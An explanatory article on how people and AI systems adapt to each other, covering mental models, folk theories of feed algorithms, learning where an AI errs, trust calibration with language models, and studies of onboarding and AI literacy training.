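# How people and AI systems adapt to each other

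## What does it mean for people and AI systems to adapt to each other?

Human-AI adaptation refers to the ways people and AI systems change through repeated interaction with each other. As people use a system, they revise their idea of what it can do and change how they work with it. Some systems also change in response to their users. When both sides change over the same period, researchers call this co-adaptation. The subject draws on human-computer interaction, robotics, machine learning and psychology. It covers chatbots, coding assistants, robots, and devices that people control with signals from the brain or muscles.

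Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for dinner recipes every week. Her early requests are vague, and the answers call for ingredients she doesn't keep. After a few weeks she has learned to say how long she has and what is in the fridge. The chatbot's memory feature has also saved a note that she is vegetarian and cooks for three, which the software adds to each new conversation. By the second month her requests are shorter again because she relies on the note. What the system stored from her earlier requests now affects how she words new ones. If the company switched the memory off, requests that used to work would fail, and she might not know why.

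The idea that people and computers adapt to each other is much older than chatbots. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a preprint that reviews sixty years of writing on the subject, traces it to two texts. In 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider imagined a "man-computer symbiosis" in which a person would think with a computer as they would with a colleague. Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart described an integrated system that included the machine and the person's language, working methods and training. All of these had to develop together, so the person would change as well as the machine.

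### What changes, and how fast

When describing how people adapt to AI systems, it helps to distinguish beliefs, expectations, skills and habits, because they change at different speeds and one can change without the others. For example, a person can stop believing that a system is accurate and still open it first out of habit.

An AI system can adapt within a conversation, through saved memory, or through retraining. A typical chatbot runs on a language model whose parameters (the numbers set by training) stay fixed while people use it. Each time the user sends a message, the software feeds the model as much of the conversation as fits, so an early correction can shape a much later reply. That effect ends with the conversation. A memory feature saves text about the user and inserts it into later conversations, which changes the system's behavior only by changing the model's input. Retraining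 changes the parameters. Developers retrain the model on new data, which may include users' conversations and ratings, and everyone gets the resulting model, including people whose data wasn't used.

The timescales below are rough orders of magnitude and not measurements.

| What changes | Usual timescale | In the recipe case |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Minutes; one bad answer can be enough | She decides that its cooking times are unreliable |
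| Expectations | The first several sessions | She counts on it to leave out meat |
| Skills | Weeks of practice | She knows which details to give |
| Habits | Weeks to months | She asks the chatbot before opening a cookbook |
| System behaviour within a session | Seconds to hours | It drops mushrooms after she objects |
| Stored memory | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes it | It keeps the note about her diet |
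| Retraining | Often months, on the developer's schedule | A new model writes longer recipes for everyone |

*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of research on systems that adjust to their users, divides adaptation more coarsely, into changes within an episode, across sessions, and over the lifecycle of a system. Its example is an imagined factory aisle that workers share with mobile robots. Within a single shift, a robot starts to leave more room around a technician who cuts corners. Across shifts, the control software learns the preferred pace of an operator who keeps waving a robot aside. Over months, the operators learn where the robots give way and begin to depend on it. Nobody programmed that last change, and a one-afternoon trial would not reveal it.

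Because people and AI systems change at different speeds, each can end up adapted to an earlier version of the other. A user may spend months forming habits around a model, only for a retrained version to replace it overnight. The system's stored notes can also outlast the preferences they record, so a user who has started eating fish keeps getting vegetarian recipes.

### The basic terms

An **adaptive** system changes its own behaviour in response to the user or the situation. For example, an email program is adaptive if it tracks where someone files messages and offers the most likely folders as buttons. An **adaptable** system lets the user deliberately change its behaviour, for instance by choosing a larger font or writing a standing instruction for a chatbot to answer in British English. One product can be both. Oppermann (1994) built such a product by extending a commercial spreadsheet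 with new menu entries, keyboard shortcuts and default values that could suit a particular user and task. Users accepted the adaptations when they could control the timing and content, even if they did not start or carry out every change themselves.

**Co-adaptation** means that a person and a system each adjust to the other over repeated interaction. A spreadsheet that rearranges its menus for a user who keeps working as before is only adaptive, and a person who masters fixed software has adapted alone. In a co-adaptive system for steering a cursor with the forearm muscles, the user learns which contractions move the cursor where, while the algorithm that reads her muscle signals refits itself to the contractions she makes, so each is learning a target that the other keeps changing. Tong describes the same loop for people who teach a machine-learning system: their picture of its capabilities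 changes as they teach, and the system's model of their goals changes with what they teach it.

A **mental model** is a person's working idea of what a system does, which they use to predict its behavior. A user who thinks that a chatbot searches the web before every answer will expect it to have last night's football score. If it answers from training data alone, the prediction fails, and the user may conclude that the chatbot is careless when in fact the user's mental model was wrong. In research on human teams, a shared mental model is the overlap between the members' individual models. According to Tong, it covers the task, the equipment, what each member is good at, and who does what. Several researchers extend the term to teams that include an AI system, though it is not obvious that a file of stored notes counts as the system's half of a shared understanding.

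**Appropriate reliance** is accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer relies appropriately in 80 cases but catches none of the errors. Another user trusts the system less, accepting 70 of the 80 right answers and rejecting 15 of the 20 wrong ones, and makes 85 appropriate decisions. Accepting a wrong answer is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance. The overall acceptance rate alone doesn't show how often people make each mistake.

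Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour and an imperfect guide to trust. Moghaddam and Alipour describe an operator in an imagined factory who no longer glances up when a robot approaches. She may have become used to a reliable machine or she may have grown complacent, and an observer couldn't tell which until the robot did something unusual.

### Alignment in two directions

In AI research, alignment usually means getting AI systems to act in line with human goals and values. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, that this is only half of alignment. They propose "bidirectional human-AI alignment", which includes both aligning AI with humans and aligning humans with AI. The first means building human specifications into the training, steering and customising of systems. The second means helping people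 think critically when they use AI, work with it effectively, and change social arrangements so that people benefit from it. They treat the two as a feedback loop, since what people want from AI may shift as they use it, and systems aligned with their earlier wishes may then need to change.

Shen and colleagues divide "aligning humans with AI" into changes in thinking and changes in behaviour. The definition does not require people to take on a machine's values. The changes in thinking include gaining AI literacy (general knowledge and skill for using and judging AI), which people may get from courses, and using explanations to make sense of a particular system. They also include learning how far to rely on a system's decisions, correcting one's expectations of its accuracy, and auditing it for bias and other ethical problems. The changes in behaviour include how people work with AI as an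 assistant, a partner or a tutor. This category also covers effects on decisions, creativity and privacy, and wider effects on education, misinformation and jobs.

The list also includes regulation. A law that restricts what an AI company may do counts as society adapting to AI, so the human direction includes ways of pushing back. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the review, also specifies that "humans" includes people who never use AI but whom it may affect. The wording of the definition changed somewhat between the two versions. In 2024 the human direction "investigates" how people adapt in thought and behaviour, which mostly describes a subject of study. By 2025 it "supports human agency", which is an aim. The definition leaves open whether it is fair to ask people to adapt at all.

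Shen and colleagues based the proposal on a literature review. They began with 34,213 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024, mainly at conferences on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. A keyword search cut these to 2,136, and six research questions cut them to 411. On the human side, they found much less research on AI literacy than on explaining AI decisions. Studies of collaboration commonly assumed that the AI would be a subordinate assistant. They excluded speech, games, physical robots and self-driving vehicles, so the gaps they report are in research on text-based systems up to the start of 2024. The framework is a way of sorting research, and the paper does not test whether projects that follow it turn out better.

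### How often researchers study both sides

Moghaddam and Alipour looked at 50 works on human-AI collaboration and found only 7 in which people and AI systems both adapted. In one of these, an AI mediator drafts consensus statements for a group, and both the statements and the members' positions change from round to round. In another 12 works, only the people adapted, for example by forming a mental model from a description of how a system behaves. In 8, only the system adapted, as when a writing assistant infers a user's preferences from their edits. The remaining 23 used single-shot designs in which neither side adapted.

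The researchers selected these 50 works rather than sampling them at random. They found 124 candidates by browsing conferences and journals, searching by concept and following citations. Reading titles and abstracts narrowed these to 69, and reading full texts narrowed them to 44. The other six came from the citations of works already chosen. The researchers wanted to catalogue every mechanism in use, so they stopped when a full pass over new candidates turned up no new kind. They say they did not try to cover the whole literature.

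For that reason, it would be a mistake to report that 14 per cent of research on human-AI collaboration studies mutual adaptation. The selection could bias the figure either way. Co-adaptation was among the concepts searched for, which should have raised its share, but the stopping rule would tend to lower it, because there was no need to collect more works of a kind once one had been found. The criteria also admitted datasets and benchmarks, such as tests of how well software estimates a group's engagement, and nobody would expect adaptation there. The safer conclusion is that a search that included mutual adaptation found a handful of works on it, some of them theoretical.

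Perhaps more importantly, only 11 of the 50 works observed people and systems beyond a single episode. A study that ends after one episode can show how someone reacts to a system, but not how the two change each other over time or how a person slowly loses a skill.

Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) collected papers that already claimed to be about mutual learning or adaptation. Their scoping review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, was meant to chart the field without pooling its results. They searched three databases for work published before January 2024, found 373 records, and describe 77 papers in their main table. The vocabulary was unsettled. "Mutual adaptation" was the most common term, with 26 papers, followed by "co-adaptation" with 19, "co-learning" with 17, "mutual learning" with 13 and "co-evolution" with 9. These add up to more than 77, presumably because some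 papers use several of the terms. Researchers often treat "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" as synonyms. The review also cites a narrower usage from the robotics researcher Emma van Zoelen, for whom co-learning alternates between two stages: the partners adapt to the task and to each other (co-adaptation), and then they keep up the behaviour that works by communicating about it.

Kumar and colleagues put 84 per cent of the papers in the two-way class. That figure does not contradict the 7 in 50, since two-way adaptation was the condition for getting into the review. (The base of the percentage is 82 papers, not 77; the review is not consistent about its own total.)

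The earliest study in the review, from 2002, had eight people play a game with an animated agent in which each side tried to guess the other's state of mind. Later studies involve a simulated restaurant with a software waiter, a table that a person and a robot carry together, search and rescue after an earthquake, and cursors that people move with muscle signals. The samples tend to be small. They range from 1 to 200 participants, but 15 of the 77 papers had fewer than ten, and another 23 list none. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories. The review reports improved performance in 32 papers, but it also notes that many did not make clear what they had measured, so the figure is weak evidence that mutual adaptation helps.

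Chatbots are nearly absent from this literature. Only one of the 77 entries lists generative AI as its agent, and that entry is an essay about learning, with no participants. The search ended in early 2024, and the reviewers excluded studies of people creating things together with generative AI. The literature therefore has little on cases like the woman with the recipes, and mostly covers systems such as robot waiters and muscle-controlled cursors.

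## How do people form beliefs about what an AI system can do?

People start to form beliefs about an AI system before they use it. They may have read about it in the news, or used a rival product and expect this one to do the same things. Once they start using it, they see it get some requests right and others wrong, and they generalise from those few cases to requests they haven't tried. When an answer surprises them, they either revise their beliefs or explain the surprise away. This continues for as long as they use the system, so what they believe after a month depends partly on which failures they happened to run into.

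The psychologist Donald Norman gave an early account of this process in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983). He distinguished the conceptual model of a device, which is the accurate and complete description that a designer or teacher works out, from the user's mental model, which only has to work well enough to guide what the user does. Norman found that people's mental models had large gaps. People confused similar devices, forgot details of devices they hadn't used for a while, and had trouble "running" their models to predict what a device would do next.

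Some of Norman's evidence came from watching people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while they thought aloud. Most of them had used several kinds of calculator and mixed up the features. They pressed the clear button several times before each new problem on every machine, although only the simplest type needed clearing. One woman refused to use the memory because she was afraid of erasing it by accident. Norman called such habits superstitions, but he also thought them sensible. An extra press takes almost no effort, and one rule for every calculator saves the user from remembering what each one needs. A chatbot user who ends every request with "check your answer carefully" may be taking a similar precaution.

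### Folk theories of social media feeds

Social media companies don't publish the full rules by which their software ranks and hides posts, so users have no manual to consult, as they would for a calculator's clear button. Researchers have therefore studied the folk theories users develop instead.

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly resemble the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and income. Twenty-five did not know that the feed hid anything. They thought they missed friends' posts because they scrolled too fast or logged in too rarely. The researchers then showed each participant everything their friends had posted, next to what the feed had displayed. Because they didn't know the feed hid posts, some participants had wrongly assumed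 that a friend whose posts they didn't see had left Facebook or had chosen not to share things with them.

Most of the 15 who knew about the filter had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. Seven reasoned that with so much material on the site, something had to be filtering it. Awareness went together with active use. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, while none of the six who had never adjusted their feed did. How long someone had been on Facebook made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues concluded that seeing an algorithm's output isn't enough to reveal it, and that people need to engage with it actively. But awareness could also lead to active use, since people who suspect a filter have a reason to look for its settings.

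The participants who knew about the filter acted on their theories. Many believed that liking and commenting on a friend's posts would show them more of that friend's posts, and one ignored certain people to keep them out of her feed. Others thought the feed had a limited number of places, so unfollowing one person would let in another. A few commented on their own posts to spread them further. The researchers emailed all the participants two to six months later. Of the 30 who replied, 21 said they had begun trying to control what they saw. Some had become choosier about what they "liked" because they now expected it to affect the feed. These are self-reports, and people whose habits had changed may have been more inclined to reply.

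A later study of 40 Facebook users, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), collected ten folk theories. Users could develop theories quickly when the interface gave visible hints about what the algorithm was doing, and they made plans based on them.

DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) studied where these theories come from in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram, and had them arrange cards to show which factors they thought decided who saw their posts. Nearly all the participants drew on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with what they had heard from friends or read elsewhere. An exchange student noticed that Instagram did not favour her American friends over those in Singapore, and concluded that location hardly mattered. Another participant saw a button for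 hiding certain kinds of content and inferred that the type of content must affect the ranking.

The researchers then handed out cards with factors that the participants had not mentioned. The researchers judged 17 of the 28 theories to be malleable and 8 to be rigid, and could not classify the other 3. One participant, who said he understood only 10 to 20 per cent of how Facebook's feed worked, tripled the number of factors in his model. People with rigid theories tended to extrapolate from their own observations.

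DeVito and colleagues treat a folk theory as looser than a mental model. It is a set of guiding beliefs rather than a full account of how something works, and it is good enough if it helps the user reach a goal. For example, a student from India got little response to his Instagram photos until he started adding hashtags, and he now believes that hashtags mainly determine who sees a post. This belief may be wrong and still help him get more responses. However, someone whose theory keeps working has little reason to test it, and may not notice when the platform changes.

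### Learning where a system fails

Because the platforms keep their rules secret, the researchers could not check whether anyone's theory was right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, avoided this problem by building the system themselves. They focused on its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In their online game, workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but paid nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. The defects were random, so workers could not learn to spot them and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

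One worker's record shows each step. Marvin failed on every small circle. The worker accepted a wrong recommendation about a small red circle, lost money, and began to override Marvin on small red circles. But she kept accepting its advice on small blue ones and lost money several more times before she overrode those too. After one more mistake on a red one, she seems to have combined the two lessons, and from then on she overrode Marvin on small circles of any colour. Her first rule was too narrow, but a rule to override Marvin on every small object would have been too broad and would have lost her the pay for small squares.

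The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless ones. Workers earned more when a single rule described Marvin's errors (such as red squares) than when it took two (red squares or small circles). They earned less when each object had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider. Workers still improved with practice when Marvin failed on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and never on others. In the hardest version, Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of the rest, and the share of workers making the right choice stayed near half. But accepting Marvin's advice on objects that did not fit the rule earned only 1 cent on average in this version, so some workers may have understood the rule and decided that the risk was not worth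 it.

An invented example with the same payoffs shows why a less accurate system can serve a team better. Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects are small circles. System A gets every small circle wrong and everything else right. System B gets only 10 of every 100 objects wrong, but the user can see no pattern in its errors.

| System | Right in 100 cases | What the user does | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
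| A | 80 | Accepts everything, before learning the pattern | 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents |
| A | 80 | Overrides every small circle | 80 × 4 = 320 cents |
| B | 90 | Accepts everything | 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents |

System B would have to be right 96 times in 100 to match what an experienced user earns with A. But A is the better choice only if the user learns the pattern. A user who still accepts 8 or more of A's 20 errors would earn more with B. A's advantage would also disappear if accepting an error cost 4 cents instead of 16, because an experienced user would then earn 320 cents with either system.

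Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider how easily users can learn when a system makes errors, even if doing so makes the system slightly less accurate. Their advice is based on a simple game that gave players feedback immediately after every decision, which doctors and loan officers rarely get. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research has compared how different patterns of error affect human-AI teams. Developers can also tell users directly how a system performs on particular kinds of cases, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes. An update that changes which cases the system gets wrong can undo what users have learned, even if it makes the system more accurate.

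### Generalising from one answer to another

Marvin's objects differed in a few visible features, but a language model accepts questions on any subject, so its users have to guess how well it will do on nearly all of them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that guess. They give the example of two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may realize that the first is only good for arithmetic and use it only for that. After seeing the second solve a hard problem, she may trust it with all of mathematics and get more wrong answers from it than from the first, even though it can do everything the first can.

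To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked paid participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and asked whether this changed their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, covering subjects such as law, mathematics and logical puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers favoured pairs that were more likely to have an effect. They collected 18,972 judgements.

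BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the survey, could partly predict these judgements. On average, it gave a probability of 0.46 that people would change their belief after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The difficulty of the question seemed to matter too. If a model got an easy question about colour right, that would do little to persuade people that it could handle hard chemistry, but a wrong answer would make them doubt that it could.

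Real models sometimes failed where people did not expect it. In one case, participants became more confident in Llama-2 (70B), a model from Meta, after it correctly worked out who ended up in which position in a football match, but it then failed on an almost identical question about another player. In another case, it calculated an economic quantity correctly but got some basic arithmetic wrong.

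Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well their performance matched people's expectations. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one question is *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*). A larger α puts more weight on having doubted the wrong answers. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when her belief exceeds α/(1 + α). With α = 1 that threshold is 50 per cent, and with α = 99 it is 99 per cent. (Marvin's payoffs correspond to α = 4, or a threshold of 80 per cent.)

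At the 50 per cent threshold, GPT-4 scored highest, with 0.569. At 99 per cent it scored lowest, with 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. The researchers attribute this to false confidence, because large models answer more questions correctly, which raises people's expectations even on the questions the models get wrong. The evidence for this reversal is thin. The gap of 0.013 between GPT-4 and Alpaca is small for a test on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs in this part came from BERT's predictions rather than from people. Participants also saw only one answer at a time from a model whose name they didn't know, so the study cannot show how expectations develop over weeks of use.

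### What readers infer from a model's wording

Users also judge an answer by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answer with the model's own. The model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, or to the statement that its answer was true. Users normally don't see these numbers. The 301 participants read a question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o.

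The researchers used a measure called AUC to test how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while that of people who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. These readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. People may overestimate models less in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right.

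In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers judged the answers more accurately in cases where the wording matched the model's confidence.

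Ordinary chatbots don't reliably provide such wording. Moghaddam and Alipour describe research in which models rarely expressed doubt unless prompted, and tended to sound too sure when they were. Better wording can close only part of the gap, because the models' own confidence is also imperfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing one's average error rate from knowing which answers are wrong. A model that gets 75 per cent of questions right and reports 75 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reader find the errors. In one scenario from the paper, cutting a model's error rate from 25 to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of its correct ones.

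### Measuring what people believe

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly. Norman pointed out that a psychologist has only her own model of the user's model, and different methods can give different results for the same person.

Interviews show how people reason, but they can also change the beliefs they are meant to record. One participant in a study by DeVito and colleagues stated his theory as fact, then called it a guess when challenged. Surveys can reach many more people. In *What's the Folk Theory?* (2017), French and Hancock asked thousands of people for metaphors describing Facebook's and Twitter's feeds, and used statistics to group the metaphors into folk theories. But a metaphor can reveal someone's attitude to a feed without showing whether they could predict what it will do.

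Prediction tasks directly test people's beliefs about what an AI system can do. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, people played a game with an AI partner and then answered questions about its abilities. Those who won more often also gave better estimates. Good estimates may have helped them win, or winning may have helped them learn what the partner could do.

Reliance behaviour shows what people do when something is at stake, but it depends on their preferences as well as their beliefs. Someone who thinks that Marvin is 85 per cent likely to be right should accept its advice when a mistake costs 16 cents. If a mistake cost 40 cents, she should refuse it, because she would need to be about 91 per cent sure that Marvin was right. Behaviour can also reflect habit. Some of Norman's calculator users knew that their extra button presses were unnecessary, but anyone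 who saw only the presses would have thought they believed otherwise.

The measures diverge most clearly in Steyvers and colleagues' results. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped readers predict when it was right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most readers lacked the knowledge to do better. Across these experiments they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent for the model. A reader who correctly doubts a chatbot's answer still has to find a better one, whereas Marvin's users could press a button for the right answer whenever they doubted the advice, so a better mental model immediately earned them more.

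## Does training help people rely on AI at the right times?

Players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game learned when to override Marvin, the game's AI, by losing money on its mistakes. Few hospitals or banks would want their staff to learn that way. Training is supposed to prevent harmful mistakes by teaching people in advance when to accept a system's output. Onboarding does this for one system, while AI literacy courses cover AI in general.

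### When people and AI do worse together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, measured the problem that training would have to solve. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how widely the scores spread), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

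People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse, by 0.23, than the better of people alone or AI alone. Judged only by measured performance, using only the stronger of the two would have worked better on average.

The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing or making images, showed a gain from combining people and AI (+0.19), but there were too few of these comparisons to rule out no gain. Who was better at the task mattered even more. The combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

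One group of researchers used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. When it was classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they analysed, the person made the final decision, so the result depended on that judgement. But training is not the only remedy, since people would have scored four percentage points higher on the hotel reviews by accepting all the AI's answers.

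Most of those experiments predate current chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with an almost entirely different set of studies. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so the exact figures are less reliable than those from 2024.

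### Teaching people where one system fails

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) studied what newcomers want to know about an AI system by interviewing 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for particular predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the system's general strengths and weaknesses and what its developers had designed it to optimise.

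Partly inspired by that study, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave new users a "human-AI card". It lists the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data, the purpose it was trained for, and its accuracy on average and on particular kinds of case. One card described a system that detects traffic lights in blurred road photos. The system was right on 90 per cent of photos with more than five traffic lights, but only 62 per cent of those with one to four.

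A card like this describes the AI's errors, but people may already know how to handle some of them. Mozannar and colleagues therefore built an algorithm, IntegrAI, to find the cases where people misjudge the AI. They first had 25 people look for traffic lights in the photos with and without the AI. They recorded what people answered on their own and when they pressed a button to use the AI's answer. For each photo, the right choice was to use the AI if it was correct and the person was wrong, and otherwise to ignore it.

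The next step is to find groups of similar cases. A model called CLIP converts each photo into a list of numbers, so that photos with similar content get similar numbers, and the algorithm adds the AI's output to the list. If *z* is the resulting list for one case, a region contains every case for which

‖*w* ∘ (*z* − *c*)‖ < γ,

where *c* is the centre of the region, γ is its radius, and the weights *w* determine how much each number counts. Each region comes with one instruction, either to use the AI or to ignore it. The algorithm looks for the region whose instruction would prevent the most mistakes:

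gain = mistakes people make now − mistakes they would make if they followed the instruction.

Suppose people now get 12 of the 40 photos in a region wrong, and would get 7 wrong if they ignored the AI there. The gain is 5 fewer mistakes. If people already ignored the AI on all 40, the gain would be zero, however often the AI failed. The algorithm favours regions that are neither too small nor too large and where the instruction is right for most cases. After adding one region, it searches for the next among the remaining mistakes.

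Users can't interpret a list of numbers, so a language model describes each region in words. It drafts a description from captions of 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside. The algorithm then finds the outside case that fits the draft best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and prompts the model for a better description. One region, for example, contained night-time highways without cars. The first draft left out the absence of cars, because captions mention cars only when there are some. After the algorithm added a busy city street at night from outside the region, the model's new description specified a clear highway. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) had already shown why wording matters. Its participants had to work out the AI's weak spots from examples, and only about half succeeded.

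Each region becomes a lesson. The user tries one photo from the region, can use the AI's answer if she wants, and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then reads the description and the instruction, sees how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and can browse more photos from it. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons with people recruited online. Each traffic-light condition had 50 participants, who each judged 20 photos. The researchers also tested the lessons on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. GPT-3.5 suggested an answer to each question, with a one-sentence explanation. While they worked, some participants saw on-screen recommendations on whether to use the AI in each case.

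| Condition | Traffic lights, % correct | Exam questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Lessons and on-screen recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| On-screen recommendations only | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Practice with feedback, no descriptions | 80.4 | Not tested |

For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without them. This was the only training or recommendation condition that differed significantly from that baseline (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). People who took the lessons also used the AI's answer more often and decided faster. On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. The on-screen recommendations seemed to lower accuracy on these questions when people had no lessons, but the drop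 was not significant after correction (p = 0.101). Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons helped little here because the AI was so much better than the participants, and because its explanations often made clear that a question lacked necessary information. Every participant had also seen the human-AI card, so the experiments test only what the lessons add to it.

The full lessons beat practice with feedback by 2.2 points, which is little more than the statistical uncertainty in that difference. The gap is too uncertain to support the researchers' inference that their regions taught people something more than familiarity with the task. People might learn nearly as much from trying some well-chosen cases and seeing the answers, which would be much easier to provide than a set of verbal rules.

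### General AI literacy

Lessons like these require labelled cases and records of how people use one system, and they may go out of date when the developer changes it. General AI literacy should be useful for many systems. According to *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), Long and Magerko defined it in 2020 as the ability to understand how AI works, evaluate it critically, and communicate and collaborate with it effectively. Ng and colleagues divided it in 2021 into knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and dealing with ethical issues.

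These frameworks don't cover where a particular product fails. A course can teach people that chatbots sometimes state wrong answers confidently, but not which particular answers are wrong. People may then become more suspicious of every answer and reject more correct ones along with the wrong ones.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to read one of two texts. One was a short introduction to ChatGPT. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Those who had read the longer text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong recommendations, against 56 per cent in the other group, a difference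 that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected more of the correct ones, 37 per cent against 19 per cent. Overall, they relied on ChatGPT appropriately in about 57 per cent of cases, against about 63 per cent in the other group. With so few students, the size of this gap is very uncertain.

Telling people to distrust AI has also had poor results. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Encouraging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the researchers' own centre, TRR 318.

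Other short texts have worked. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. That warning told people where to expect errors, but a more general text has also helped. Morrill and Noetel (2023), whom Puppart and Aru also cite, reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance with a five-minute text on AI literacy. General instruction can therefore do more than make people suspicious.

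Practice may help more than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why they fail, then practised judging prompts, checking answers and revising their requests. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out important information.

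| What pupils did | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a prompt that lacked information | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The pupils who took the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly better final scores. They rejected more of the bad prompts but few more of the good ones, which suggests they became more selective, though the difference between the workshop's effects on the two kinds of prompt was not statistically significant. The clearest change was that they asked more follow-up questions.

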